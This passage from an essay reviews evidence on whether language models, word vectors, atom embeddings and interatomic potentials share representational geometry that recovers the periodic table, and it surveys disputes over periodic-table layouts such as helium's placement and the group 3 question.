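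One of their results fits the coarse reading less well. Within single classes, where photographs differ only in fine detail, RSA reached 77 to 85% of the vision models' level, about the same proportion as between classes. Image and text models therefore seem to share some fine detail as well.

Shi and colleagues think that both critiques partly reflect how the researchers measured agreement. In a denser collection, an item's ten nearest neighbours lie closer to it, so the test becomes stricter as the collection grows. Overlaps are comparable only if k/n, the number of neighbours divided by the size of the collection, is about the same. This explains only part of the fall that Koepke and colleagues found. In Shi and colleagues' tests with up to 16,384 images, overlap fell steeply between vision and language models but hardly at all between copies of one language model that started from different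 random numbers.

Their objection to Gröger and colleagues is more serious. The threshold for CKA is set by the best score in the shuffled data, which tends to come from the layers whose activations spread over the most directions, because chance scores are highest there. The best real match may be in different layers. If chance scores rise in one layer as models get bigger, the threshold rises too, and the correction can remove a real trend in another layer. The table gives Shi and colleagues' correlations between the size of language models and their best CKA with vision models.

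| Family of language models | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the corrected trend kept its direction in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. That seems right, although their evidence is also fragile. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for statistical significance. For BLOOMZ at the middle layer, skipping the routine step of limiting extreme values before the comparison changed the CKA trend from 0.70 to −1.00 and the neighbour trend from 0.84 to −0.92. So even the finding that survived the shuffling depends on how researchers prepare the vectors.

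Two other groups looked for shared structure beyond neighbourhoods. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, connected all the items in each model with the shortest possible network of links and counted the links that two models had in common. This count generally rose with model size, even after the shuffling correction, but fell sharply when they also required the links to have similar lengths. They take the overlap as evidence of global agreement about which items are related. However, Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the count is mostly another measure of local agreement.

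In *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared directions instead. They rotated one model's space to fit another's, then checked whether steps such as the one from "cat" to "dog" pointed the same way in both. The average cosine, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.91 between language models and 0.49 between vision and language models. Untrained networks scored near zero. These figures are for whole categories, each represented by the average of its members. For individual images and captions, they were 0.18 and 0.19 lower, as would be expected if models match best on broad classes.

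Agreement on broad classes may be enough to recover a taxonomy. To find the halogens in a cluster, a researcher needs agreement about which elements are near each other. A claim about a spiral also needs the overall shape to match, and the evidence for convergence is weakest for overall shape. A study of the elements also can't repeat the test that Koepke and colleagues ran, because there are only 118 elements. Five neighbours out of 50 elements are 10% of the collection, which is ten times coarser than the 1% at which image and text models agreed.

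### Which layer?

A paper's summary often reports only the best-matching layer, and other layers can give very different results. *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations* compared every layer of four small language models with human data on colours, musical tones, tastes and emotions. The prompts were short phrases, such as "The description of color given as" followed by a computer code for the colour.

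In Llama-3-8B, the colours formed only fragments of a pattern in the early layers, then a ring much like the human colour wheel, which deteriorated in later layers. Two other models showed the same rise and fall. In the fourth, Qwen-3-4B, the match recovered briefly in the deeper layers before falling again. Tones formed a smooth arc in the middle layers and lost it later. The human-like arrangement of emotions deteriorated much less. So a researcher who looked only at the last layer might conclude that these models organise emotions as people do, but colours much less so, while one who looked at the best layer for each would say that the models organise both as people do.

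The taste results also show how much the choice of score matters. At its best layer, taste did well on a score that rotates one two-dimensional map onto another and measures the remaining mismatch, but its RSA was low. The maps had already lost any distances that don't fit in two dimensions, while RSA used all the distances.

The researchers recalculated their results on 1,000 random resamplings of the items, which shows whether a few unusual colours or tastes produced the match. It does not show how high the best of some thirty layers would score by chance. Measuring that would require shuffling the labels repeatedly and searching for the best layer after each shuffle. Another solution is to choose the layer using half of the items and report its score on the other half.

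Shah and colleagues argue that a model's alignment with people always depends partly on the assumptions used to compare them. The choice of layer is one of those assumptions. The spiral in Llama, for example, was found at one layer after one particular prompt.

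## Whether the structure comes from our texts or from the world

The score alone does not show why a match beats shuffled labels. The vectors could reflect how the elements behave or only how chemists write about them. These are hard to separate, since chemists write about some elements similarly partly because those elements behave similarly. To address this, some researchers have calculated which shapes word counts produce on their own, and others have trained models on atoms without any prose.

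### How counting words produces a circle

Word2Vec learns only from which words occur near one another. Tshitoyan and colleagues found the structure of the periodic table in vectors it learned from materials science abstracts, which shows that the co-occurrence statistics of those abstracts are enough to produce that structure. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains how such statistics can give a model's representations a geometric structure.

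Their calculation starts from a large table with one row and one column for every word. The entry for words i and j is approximately

Mᵢⱼ ≈ log(Pᵢⱼ / (Pᵢ × Pⱼ))

Here Pᵢⱼ is the probability of finding the two words close together, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their overall frequencies. An entry of zero means the words appear close together about as often as expected by chance, and a positive entry means they do so more often.

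Word2Vec's vectors come, to a good approximation, from the *eigenvectors* of this table. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word, that keeps its proportions when we multiply it by the table, growing or shrinking by a factor called its eigenvalue. Word2Vec keeps the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, and each supplies one coordinate of every word's vector.

Four words are enough to see a circle appear. Suppose that the names of the seasons have these invented entries:

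| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Summer | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Autumn | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Winter | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

The eigenvector (1, 1, 1, 1) has the largest eigenvalue, 2.2, but it gives every season the same coordinate. The next two, (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), both have an eigenvalue of 0.8. If we use these two as coordinates, spring is at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1), so the seasons lie on a circle in the right order. All we assumed was that each entry depends only on how far apart two seasons are.

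Karkada and colleagues call this property translation symmetry and prove that it has the same effect in general. When words are evenly spaced around a cycle, the coordinates are sine and cosine waves. If co-occurrence falls off smoothly with distance, the slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues, so a plot of the two leading coordinates shows a circle. Faster waves add ripples in the other dimensions.

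Words on a scale with two ends, such as historical years, also get wave-shaped coordinates, but their curve stays open. The chemical elements also form an ordered series, so they could fall on a curve in a plot even if the model doesn't treat them as a repeating cycle.

In English Wikipedia, the co-occurrence of two months falls off roughly exponentially with the time between them, and the predicted curves closely match both word vectors and the internal vectors of a large language model. The researchers also made a theoretical map of the 48 contiguous US states by assuming that co-occurrence depends only on the distance between the states' centres. Its leading patterns resembled those in the language model. A linear probe can recover positions from a few slow waves like these, so a probe that finds latitude in a model may be detecting little more than a consequence of how often words occur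 together.

The proofs cover word vectors, which are the same in every sentence, but language models can also use context. "May" is also an auxiliary verb, which distorts its place in the circle of months. When a prompt made clear that "May" meant the month, the circle became rounder from layer to layer. The theory doesn't yet cover how the model uses the surrounding words to do this.

### A taxonomy from four words

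*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) extends the argument from circles to classifications. It uses WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns by the relation "is a", so that "owl" comes under "bird" and "bird" under "animal". Words that are fewer steps apart in this hierarchy tend to occur together more often. For example, "tree" appears near "plant" more often than near "organism".

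One of their examples has "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, and then "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish". They fit the average co-occurrence entry for two words that are d steps apart with

f(d) = 1.967 × e^(−1.235d)

The four most specific words show how this curve produces a taxonomy. "Flower" and "tree" are two steps apart, one up to "plant" and one down again. "Flower" and "bird" are four steps apart. The formula gives 1.967 for a word with itself, 0.166 for two words in the same branch and 0.014 for two words in different branches. These are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the resulting four-by-four table:

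| Flower, tree, bird, fish | Calculation | Eigenvalue | What it separates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.967 + 0.166 + 2 × 0.014 | 2.16 | Nothing |
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | 1.967 + 0.166 − 2 × 0.014 | 2.11 | Plants from animals |
| 1, −1, 0, 0 | 1.967 − 0.166 | 1.80 | Flowers from trees |
| 0, 0, 1, −1 | 1.967 − 0.166 | 1.80 | Birds from fish |

The broad division comes before the two finer ones. Including "organism", "plant" and "animal" in the table widens the gaps between the leading eigenvalues, which become about 3.47, 2.71 and 1.80. Nava and Wyart prove that the divisions always run from coarse to fine in a complete binary tree, where every general word has exactly two words directly below it, as long as co-occurrence is positive and falls with distance.

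The effect on distances is small. With these numbers, the vectors for "flower" and "tree" are 1.90 apart, and those for "flower" and "bird" are 1.98 apart, a difference of 4%. Real counts for individual pairs scatter around the average, so noise could easily hide a difference of this size in any one case.

Nava and Wyart therefore sampled up to 5,000 trees of 15 words for each starting word and measured how well the leading eigenvectors of the real vectors agreed with the predicted ones. The agreement was much stronger for word2vec than for a baseline with shuffled labels. It was also much stronger than the baseline for Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, which the theory does not cover. For Gemma they used the *unembedding* vectors, which the model uses to score each possible next word.

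Nava and Wyart also offer a simpler explanation for an earlier finding about Gemma. Other researchers had found that the step from a general concept to a more specific one, such as from "animal" to "bird", is roughly at right angles to the vector for the general concept. Those researchers thought this helped the model change the kind of animal without changing whether something is an animal. Nava and Wyart found nearly the same right angles in artificial vectors computed from the fitted curve, and they conclude that such organisation "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it".

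The second half of that sentence goes too far. The calculation shows that word counts are enough to produce the geometry, but not that Gemma's geometry has no other cause. Shuffled labels are also an easy baseline to beat. One would most expect to find word statistics in unembedding vectors, which are used to predict words, whereas the Llama spiral came from layer 20 of 80, after a prompt. Nava and Wyart also left out words with several meanings, where a language model's use of context would matter most.

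Given their result, a researcher should run the same procedure on word2vec vectors trained on similar text as a baseline, and credit a language model only with what it adds. The theorem also applies whether or not a taxonomy is true. If fans of a fantasy series wrote millions of words about two families of dragons, with two species in each, and mentioned related species together more often than unrelated ones, the same divisions would appear in a model trained on that text.

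### Whether the hidden variable is in the world

An experiment by Karkada and colleagues suggests that a geometry made by word counts can still reflect the world. They took their table of how often words occur together in Wikipedia, removed every co-occurrence between two months, and built new vectors from what was left. The months (without the ambiguous "May") still formed a circle in the right order, and the new vectors came close to restoring the missing entries.

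The information came from other words. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Karkada and colleagues describe this with a hidden variable t, the time of year:

P(i | t) = P(i) × (1 + g(t − tᵢ))

Suppose each word's frequency varies over the year and peaks at a particular time. Two words with nearby peaks will then co-occur more often than chance. If many words in the vocabulary are seasonal, they produce large eigenvalues in the co-occurrence matrix, and deleting the 144 entries for pairs of months hardly changes the leading eigenvectors. In the Wikipedia data, a handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to put the months in order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

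So the circle reflects the seasons, which exist whether or not anybody writes about them, and doesn't depend on people listing the months. But where the writers live affects which months a word is linked to. The ski season in Chile is in the middle of the year, so an encyclopedia written mainly by Chileans would link "ski" to "July". If equal numbers of writers came from each hemisphere, "ski" would have two peaks, six months apart. Some seasonal words also follow customs rather than weather. People write about Christmas in December because that is the date people chose for it, even in Australia, where December is in summer.

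Weekdays show the limits of this test even more clearly. Llama also represents them in a circle, but no physical cycle lasts seven days. The seven-day week is a convention that governs when people work, worship and rest. If we deleted every sentence that mentions two weekdays, a model could probably still recover their order from words such as "weekend" and "church". A structure can therefore be spread through the whole vocabulary and still come from a human convention.

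Either kind of source could explain the arrangement of the elements. One hidden variable might be the number of outer electrons, which largely determines what compounds an element forms and therefore whether its name appears near "salt", "corrosive" or "inert". Another might be the periodic table itself, since chemists learn it at school and write phrases like "halogens such as chlorine and bromine".

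Karkada and colleagues' method suggests a test. A researcher could take a collection like Tshitoyan and colleagues' abstracts and delete every sentence that names two elements, along with words such as "halogen" and "group". If the periodic table's columns disappeared from the vectors, they came from chemists' lists of elements. If the columns survived, the information must come from what chemists report about each element separately. Even then, the table may have influenced which properties chemists chose to report. A model that isn't trained on chemists' writing avoids this problem.

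### Counting compounds instead of words

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2018) made an early attempt in *Atom2Vec*. They took chemical formulas from the Materials Project, a database of about 60,000 inorganic compounds, and tabulated how often each element occurs in each kind of surroundings. For example, bismuth selenide, Bi₂Se₃, adds one count to bismuth's row, under "two of this element with three selenium atoms", and one to selenium's row, under "three of this element with two bismuth atoms". The table had 85 rows and 54,032 kinds of surroundings. The researchers then used singular value decomposition, a close relative of the eigenvector method above, to compress each row to a short vector, typically 20 numbers.

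Four columns of the periodic table formed clear groups among the 34 main-group elements: the alkali metals, the alkaline earth metals, oxygen's column and the halogens. The columns headed by boron, carbon and nitrogen merged into one large cluster. Thallium, from boron's column, was close to the alkali metals, and lead, from carbon's, was close to the alkaline earths. The groups therefore don't match the table exactly, although Zhou and colleagues say they do.

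The misplaced elements are some of the best evidence that the method picked up real chemical behavior. Thallium often gives up a single electron, as sodium does, and lead often gives up two, as calcium does. A method that copied the periodic table would have put thallium in boron's column.

The vectors also let a small neural network predict the energies of four-element crystals more accurately than each element's row and column in the periodic table did. The comparison slightly favors the vectors, because the researchers padded the row and column numbers with random noise to match the vectors' length.

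Atom2Vec is still a co-occurrence method. *Distributed Representations of Atoms and Materials for Machine Learning* (2021) describes it as the idea behind word vectors applied to atoms, and discusses it alongside the vectors that Tshitoyan and colleagues made from abstracts. But Atom2Vec learns from which atoms occur together in compounds, while those vectors learn from which words occur together in text. A writer can mention sodium and chlorine together in any sentence, but chemistry limits the proportions in which they form a stable compound.

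People still influence the counts, because they decide which compounds go into the database. Chemists often look for new materials by taking a known compound and replacing one element with another from the same column. If they try potassium wherever sodium has worked, the two will have similar entries partly because the periodic table guided the search. Zhou and colleagues also chose to ignore how the atoms are arranged in space, drop compounds of more than four elements, leave out rare elements and count duplicate entries separately.

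Different sources seem to lead to similar groups of elements. In *Element similarity in high-dimensional materials representations*, Onwuli, Hegde and colleagues (2023) compared element vectors from physical properties, crystal structures, scientific text and deep-learning models, and found that the elements clustered into familiar families. That would be surprising if the families came only from the way people write about chemistry.

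### Models that learn from energies

*Interatomic potentials* are further removed from text. Such a model receives the atomic number and position of every atom in a material and predicts the material's energy and the force on each atom. It learns from quantum-mechanical calculations, so its training data doesn't need to label chlorine as a halogen.

Li and Walsh (2025) compared seven of these models in *Platonic representation of foundation machine learning interatomic potentials*. Each model has its own coordinates, and the vectors differ in length, so they can't be compared directly. Li and Walsh therefore chose 100 reference atoms, called anchors, and described every other atom by its similarity to each anchor. If a chlorine atom has a similarity of 0.9 to the first anchor and 0.2 to the second, its new vector begins (0.9, 0.2), whatever its original coordinates were. They did this for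 282,847 atoms in 27,136 structures.

The averaged new vectors for each element had much the same arrangement in all seven models. The halogens clustered together, as did the elements in the nitrogen column and those in the oxygen column, and fluorine, chlorine, bromine and iodine followed a smooth path. An untrained network with random weights showed no chemical grouping, even though it had the same inputs and went through the same procedure, so neither the atomic numbers nor the anchors can explain the columns.

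The study has since appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. In the university's announcement, Kakar's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials*, Walsh said, "We are advancing the materials models toward Plato's 'ideal' reality."

The study had too few independent models to support that description. Three of the seven are the small, medium and large versions of one model, trained on the same data. The seven belong to three families and were trained on two collections of materials. Their representations also differ in detail. The overlap between an atom's nearest neighbours in two models was always below 0.38, and was near zero between the Orb family and the models with rotational symmetry built into their design.

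Li and Walsh also looked at two crystal forms of titanium dioxide. The models broadly agreed about the material but not about what distinguishes the two forms. On that difference, the similarity between the largest model and the others was only 0.14 to 0.47, where 1 means full agreement.

A second group, Chorna, Tisi and colleagues (2025), reached a less Platonic conclusion in *Comparing the latent features of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials*. They took four models with very different designs and tried to calculate one model's vectors from another's. An error of 0 means a perfect reconstruction, and 1 is about what one would get by always guessing the average vector. A single linear map for all atoms had an average error of 0.66, so it missed roughly 44% of the variation. Separate maps for small neighbourhoods of similar atoms reduced the error to 0.37.

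Chorna and colleagues don't find this surprising, because the training task only weakly limits what a model represents. A model could store the energy in one number and use the others for unrelated details. Their result is compatible with a shared periodic table, since an atom's element and column may account for only part of its vector. Two models can therefore sort the elements in the same way and still differ in much of what else they represent. These errors are a serious problem for the larger claim that the models represent matter in the same way.

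### What people choose and what physics decides

DPA-2, another interatomic potential, shows both the groupings and the choices behind them in more detail. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained it on 18 datasets that together cover 73 elements and include alloys, battery materials, drug-like molecules, catalysts and water.

DeepModeling's *Visualization and Analysis of Learned Representations in DPA-2* shows the vectors of individual atoms on a t-SNE plot. Atoms of the same element mostly cluster together, and elements from the same column of the periodic table tend to be close. Some elements that are far apart in the table are also close on the plot. Copper, silver and gold are nearer to lithium than the other transition metals are, and calcium and strontium are close to zinc and cadmium. DeepModeling explains that copper, silver, gold and lithium each have one s electron in the outermost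 shell, while calcium, strontium, zinc and cadmium each have two.

These groupings resemble an older, short-form periodic table more than the 18-column chart, where copper is ten columns away from lithium, so DPA-2 is unlikely to have learned them from the 18-column chart. But the groupings are less certain than the developers suggest, because a t-SNE plot can misrepresent how far apart clusters are, and the developers explained the groupings only after seeing the plot. Measuring the distances between the original vectors would be a better test.

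Hydrogen formed two clusters. One was near the metals and came mainly from collections of water data, and the other was near the nonmetals and came mainly from collections of molecules. The split could reflect chemistry, since a hydrogen atom attached to oxygen behaves differently from one attached to carbon. It could also reflect how the developers assembled the data, because collections from different sources differ in more than their chemistry.

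DeepModeling gives some evidence against the second explanation. Sulfur atoms from two collections with slightly different quantum calculations overlapped in the plot and separated by their neighbouring atoms instead. Hydrogen allows a more direct check because many drug molecules contain hydrogen attached to oxygen, as in water. If those atoms are in the water cluster, the model has grouped hydrogen by its surroundings. If they are with the other hydrogen atoms from drug molecules, the collection probably matters more.

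The developers also decide how much each collection counts. The collections for alloys, drug-like molecules and catalysts have a weight of 2.0 each, while those for single metals such as titanium and tungsten have 0.1. The three heaviest collections therefore supply about 45% of the training examples. The calculations also involve choices, because exact quantum mechanics is too slow for large systems and researchers use different approximations. The settings vary so much between collections that Zhang and colleagues gave each one its own output network.

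None of these choices specifies which elements are similar, though. The developers can include thousands of chlorides, but the quantum calculation determines how much the energy changes when bromine replaces chlorine. The model learns from quantum theory rather than from measurements, but experiments have tested that theory extremely well. The potentials are therefore better evidence than Atom2Vec that the columns have a basis outside chemists' habits.

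The choice of data still determines where the shared structure holds. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. The better an interatomic potential predicted the energies of materials, the more its vectors resembled those of the best model. When molecules were written as strings of letters and symbols, even general language models aligned with the atomic models about as well as models built for such strings did.

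But when the researchers gave the potentials molecules very different from the materials in their training data, nearly all of them produced similar vectors that contained little information. High agreement in such a case is a sign that the models all represent the molecules poorly. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that today's models "do not yet encode truly universal structure".

They also found that training data affected a model's vectors more than its design did. A version of one model, MACE, trained on small molecules differed from nearly all the models trained on materials, including another version of MACE. Chorna and colleagues compared versions of MACE trained on different collections of materials and found that they could reconstruct one another with an average error of 0.31, less than half the error between models of different designs. This seems to conflict with the first finding,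 but both can hold if switching from materials to small molecules matters more than the design, and swapping one collection of materials for another matters less.

Together, the results from compounds and energies make it unlikely that the columns are only a product of how people write about chemistry. But they don't show how a language model learns the columns. Llama's training text contains descriptions of how chlorine reacts and many descriptions of the periodic table, and either would be enough for that.

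### A real tree that models did not recover

If models learn whatever real-world structure is in their data, protein sequences should be a good place to test this. Related species inherit their proteins from common ancestors, so the sequences carry traces of a real family tree. *Protein language models* learn from millions of these sequences, usually by predicting hidden or upcoming amino acids, the building blocks of proteins.

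Ektefaie, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary Reasoning Does Not Arise in Standard Usage of Protein Language Models*, tested whether the tree appears in the models' vectors. They measured the distances between the vectors, joined the closest sequences step by step into a tree, and compared it with a reference tree. Their score runs from 0, when the two trees have all the same branches, to 1, when they have none in common. Their baseline was a very simple method, Hamming distance, which counts the positions at which two sequences differ.

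| Method | TreeBase | TreeFam |
|---|---|---|
| Hamming distance | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Best existing model on each collection | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Worst existing model on each collection | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| PHYLA | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Classical alignment method | 0.65 | 0.32 |

TreeBase is a collection of trees from published studies, and TreeFam is a collection of trees for gene families. All eight existing models did worse than the simple count on TreeBase, but six of them beat it on TreeFam. Even there, the best model was far behind the classical method, which lines up the matching parts of the sequences before building a tree. Ektefaie and colleagues conclude that the models consistently fail to recover evolutionary trees, which fits the TreeBase results but is too strong for TreeFam.

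PHYLA, the researchers' own model, has 24 million parameters, while the largest protein language model in the test has 6.4 billion. But PHYLA receives many sequences at once and learns to make its distances agree with a tree. When the researchers trained the same design to fill in hidden amino acids instead, its scores worsened to 0.83 and 0.79, so the tree appeared mainly because they had trained the model to produce it.

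The negative result applies to one way of reading the vectors, which the researchers call "standard usage". This reading gives every direction in the vector space equal weight, and we saw with the six invented elements that a different weighting can turn columns into rows. A probe might find the tree in a few directions even if it doesn't show up in the distance over all directions. The reference trees could also favour a classical method that infers trees from aligned sequences, because researchers inferred many of them that way.

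An interatomic potential has to predict energies, which depend heavily on the outer electrons that also determine an element's column in the periodic table. A model that represents chlorine and bromine similarly can use what it learns about one to make predictions about the other. A protein model has to predict amino acids, and for that task, how a protein folds and what it does may matter more than which species split off first. The family tree is as real as the similarity between chlorine and bromine, but representing it was less useful for the protein models' training task.

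## Competing layouts of the periodic system

The angle in Lei and Cooper's spiral depends on an element's column in the 18-column wall chart, which is one of many layouts. A 1934 bibliography lists 133 periodic tables, the chemist Edward Mazurs catalogued about 700 in 1974, and an online database had more than 1,300 by December 2025. Most differ only in how they look on the page. Which one a model has recovered matters most for the few that differ in which elements they class together.

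### From eight columns to thirty-two

Spiral layouts of the elements are older than the familiar table. In 1862 the French geologist Alexandre-Émile Béguyer de Chancourtois wound the elements around a metal cylinder in order of atomic weight, with 16 divisions to a turn, so that similar elements often lined up. Four years later the English chemist John Newlands told a London audience that every eighth element resembled the first, like notes in a musical scale. Carey Foster, another chemist, asked whether Newlands had ever tried putting the elements in order of their initial letters. Foster was joking, but he had a serious point that any arrangement produces some coincidences. Shuffling the labels is a way to check whether a pattern in a model's vectors is also a coincidence.

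Dmitri Mendeleev published his first table in 1869. He mentioned short, longer and cubic forms, and thought a three-dimensional one would be the most natural, though attempts to build one had led nowhere. He refused to draw a spiral because he could not express the function mathematically. Lei and Cooper have a formula for their spiral, but it probably would not have satisfied him, because its input is the group number, which someone has to look up in a table.

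Mendeleev used his layout to estimate values he didn't know. *In praise of triads* (2022), by the philosopher of chemistry Eric Scerri, describes how Mendeleev illustrated this with selenium. Sulfur and tellurium are above and below it, and arsenic and bromine are on either side. The average of their four atomic weights is 79, and the measured value for selenium at the time was 78. Rebuilding a missing element's vector from the other 49 is similar. Both estimates depend on the layout, because it determines which elements count as neighbours.

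The table that Mendeleev published in 1871 had eight columns. Scerri, in *Provisional Report on Discussions on Group 3 of The Periodic Table* (2021), explains that the earliest tables had eight because their designers assumed that all the rows were equally long. This short form survives in some countries. Its advantage is that most group numbers match the element's highest oxidation state, which is roughly the number of electrons that an atom can give up or share when it forms a compound. Chlorine and manganese, for example, are both in group VII, and both reach +7. The disadvantage is that the short form puts very different elements in the same group, since chlorine is a poisonous gas and manganese is a hard metal.

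The 18-column form became the norm after Horace Deming published one in a 1923 textbook. Quantum mechanics then gave chemists a reason for its width. Electrons occupy regions around the nucleus called orbitals, which come in sets labelled s, p, d and f that hold 2, 6, 10 and 14 electrons respectively. Two columns for s, ten for d and six for p make 18. The f elements usually go in a separate strip at the bottom, and a table that includes them in the main body has 32 columns.

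### The left-step table

In 1928 the Frenchman Charles Janet proposed a table with the first two columns at the right-hand edge instead of the left. He also moved helium from the noble gases to the top of group 2. The rows of the usual table have 2, 8, 8, 18, 18, 32 and 32 places, so every length occurs twice except the first. In Janet's *left-step table* the lengths are 2, 2, 8, 8, 18, 18, 32 and 32.

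Scerri (2008) points out in *The Dual Sense of the Term "Element"* that Janet's reasons were aesthetic, but his table turned out to fit a rule about electrons. Physicists label each set of orbitals with a number n, which increases with distance from the nucleus, and a number ℓ, which is 0 for s, 1 for p, 2 for d and 3 for f. Electrons generally fill the sets in order of n + ℓ. This sum is 4 + 0 = 4 for 4s and 3 + 2 = 5 for 3d, so 4s fills first even though its n is higher. Each row of the left-step table corresponds to one value of n + ℓ. The third row, for example, runs from boron to magnesium, because 2p and 3s both have a sum of 3. In the usual table, a single row can go from 4s to 3d and then to 4p.

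It is less clear how much this correspondence proves. About 20 elements have electron arrangements that differ from the rule's predictions. Chromium, for example, should have two electrons in 4s and four in 3d, but it has one and five. The theoretical chemist Eugen Schwarz, whose work Scerri discusses, makes the more basic objection that the rule applies to isolated, neutral atoms, whereas chemistry is mostly about bound atoms, whose orbitals fill in order of n alone. If Schwarz is right, the left-step table elegantly displays a filling order that matters little to chemists.

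### Where hydrogen and helium go

Most tables put hydrogen at the top of group 1 because it has one electron, and lithium and sodium have one in their outer shell. But hydrogen is also one electron short of a full shell, as fluorine and chlorine are, and it is a gas rather than a metal, so some chemists put it with the halogens. Others put it above carbon, whose outer shell is half full like hydrogen's, or place it above the table, outside any column.

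Scerri tried in 2008 to settle the matter with *triads*. A triad is three elements in one column in which the middle atomic number is exactly the average of the other two. Sulfur, selenium and tellurium form a triad because (16 + 52) / 2 = 34. About half of the possible triads in the usual table meet this condition. Scerri argued that, because atomic number identifies an element, the best table is the one with the most triads. Moving hydrogen above fluorine adds a triad, because (1 + 17) / 2 = 9. Moving helium to group 2 removes the triad of helium, neon and argon, where (2 + 18) / 2 = 10. By this criterion, hydrogen should join the halogens and helium should stay where it is.

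By 2022 Scerri had reversed both conclusions, though he still used triads. He now noticed that the first member of a column is hardly ever part of a triad. The exceptions in the usual table are group 2, where beryllium, magnesium and calcium form a triad, and group 18, where helium, neon and argon do. Both exceptions disappear in the left-step table, because helium is the first member of group 2 and neon is the first member of group 18. Hydrogen goes back to group 1. Scerri now treated the triad of helium, neon and argon, which in 2008 had been a reason to leave helium in place, as an anomaly to remove. The atomic numbers were the same, but he now wanted triads to form a regular pattern instead of wanting as many as possible.

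His other arguments for moving helium have more to do with chemistry. Helium has two electrons in its outer shell, like beryllium and magnesium. Most chemists reply that helium is an inert gas that behaves like neon and nothing like magnesium. Scerri's first answer is that the first member of a column is often odd, most of all in the s columns, so helium may just be an extreme case. This is a weak defence, because almost any misplaced element could be excused as an extreme case. His better answer is that the table classifies elements by the structure of their atoms rather than by how the pure substances look and behave. Under ordinary conditions, fluorine and chlorine are gases, bromine is a liquid and iodine is a solid, yet nobody wants to move these halogens into separate columns.

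The halogens look different from one another, but their compounds are very similar. Comparing compounds doesn't settle where helium belongs, because it forms almost none. Helium's outer shell is also full, like neon's. In *The location and composition of Group 3 of the periodic table*, Vernon (2020) reports a referee's comment that putting helium above beryllium takes a sense of humour.

### Lanthanum or lutetium

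Scandium and yttrium are the first two members of group 3, and chemists disagree about which element belongs below them. The candidates are lanthanum (element 57) and lutetium (element 71), the first and last in a run of 15 very similar metals.

Lanthanum was the first to be placed below yttrium, partly because of a mistake. Early measurements suggested that lanthanum differs from the element before it by a d electron, as scandium and yttrium do, and that lutetium differs by an f electron. In 1937 Meggers and Scribner showed that the f set is already full at ytterbium, the element before lutetium. Lutetium's extra electron is therefore also a d electron, so the two elements have equal claims by this criterion.

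The best argument for putting lutetium in group 3 is that it keeps the ten d columns together in a 32-column table. With lanthanum there, the f elements separate group 3 from the other nine d columns. But the f elements usually form ions by losing three electrons, and Vernon points out that these ions fit the lanthanum version better. The cerium ion has one f electron, the ytterbium ion has 13 and the lutetium ion has 14, which match the elements' positions in the f row if it starts with cerium.

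Measured properties don't settle the choice between lanthanum and lutetium. Vernon plotted six properties to see which element continues the trend from scandium and yttrium more smoothly. The two did equally well on density and the energy needed to remove one electron. Lanthanum did better on ion size and the energy needed to remove a third electron, while lutetium did better on melting point and electron affinity.

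Even a clear similarity between elements can mislead us about which ones share a column. When chemists separated these metals from ores, yttrium usually came out with lutetium and its neighbours rather than with lanthanum. But Vernon notes that magnesium and calcium also end up in different fractions in a standard chemical separation, even though chemists agree that they belong in the same column. Because properties are expected to change down a column, an element's nearest neighbour in a model's geometry is not necessarily the next member of its group.

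In December 2015 the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC), which sets chemical names and standards, began a project to answer the question. *Which Elements Belong in Group 3 of the Periodic Table?*, the project announcement, described plans for a report in the journal *Pure and Applied Chemistry*. In 2021 the task group, chaired by Scerri, published a provisional report instead. Scerri wrote that the group had found "no objective means to adjudicate" and that the choice was a matter of convention. The report still leans towards lutetium as a compromise. That version keeps the elements in order, avoids splitting the d columns, and gives each block the width that quantum mechanics suggests. Critics have replied that more books print lanthanum and that few readers see the 32-column form in which the split is visible.

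IUPAC does not appear to have ruled on the question since then. It doesn't officially endorse any periodic table, and the one on its website gave each of the two places below yttrium to a whole series of 15 metals.

### Scerri's changes of mind

Scerri has also moved back and forth on whether a best layout exists. In 2008 he accepted that the shape of a table, such as a rectangle or a spiral, is a matter of choice, but he held that helium's group is a matter of fact, whether or not anybody can establish it yet. He was surprised that chemists who scorn relativism everywhere else are happy to say that all tables are equally good.

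By 2020 Scerri had given up, at least for a time, on finding an objectively optimal table. Vernon quotes him as calling the search "rather futile", and the provisional report of 2021 takes the same position. A year later he described the left-step table as the most fundamental form. The last two positions don't flatly contradict each other, since the task group was choosing a chart for classrooms and the 2022 article is about what underlies the chart. Still, all these changes came from the weight he gave to regularity, chemistry and quantum theory, not from any discovery about helium. Whether that counts against treating the groups as natural kinds is a separate question, but it does mean that a model trained on this literature will have good arguments for incompatible tables in its training data.

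### What the known compounds allowed

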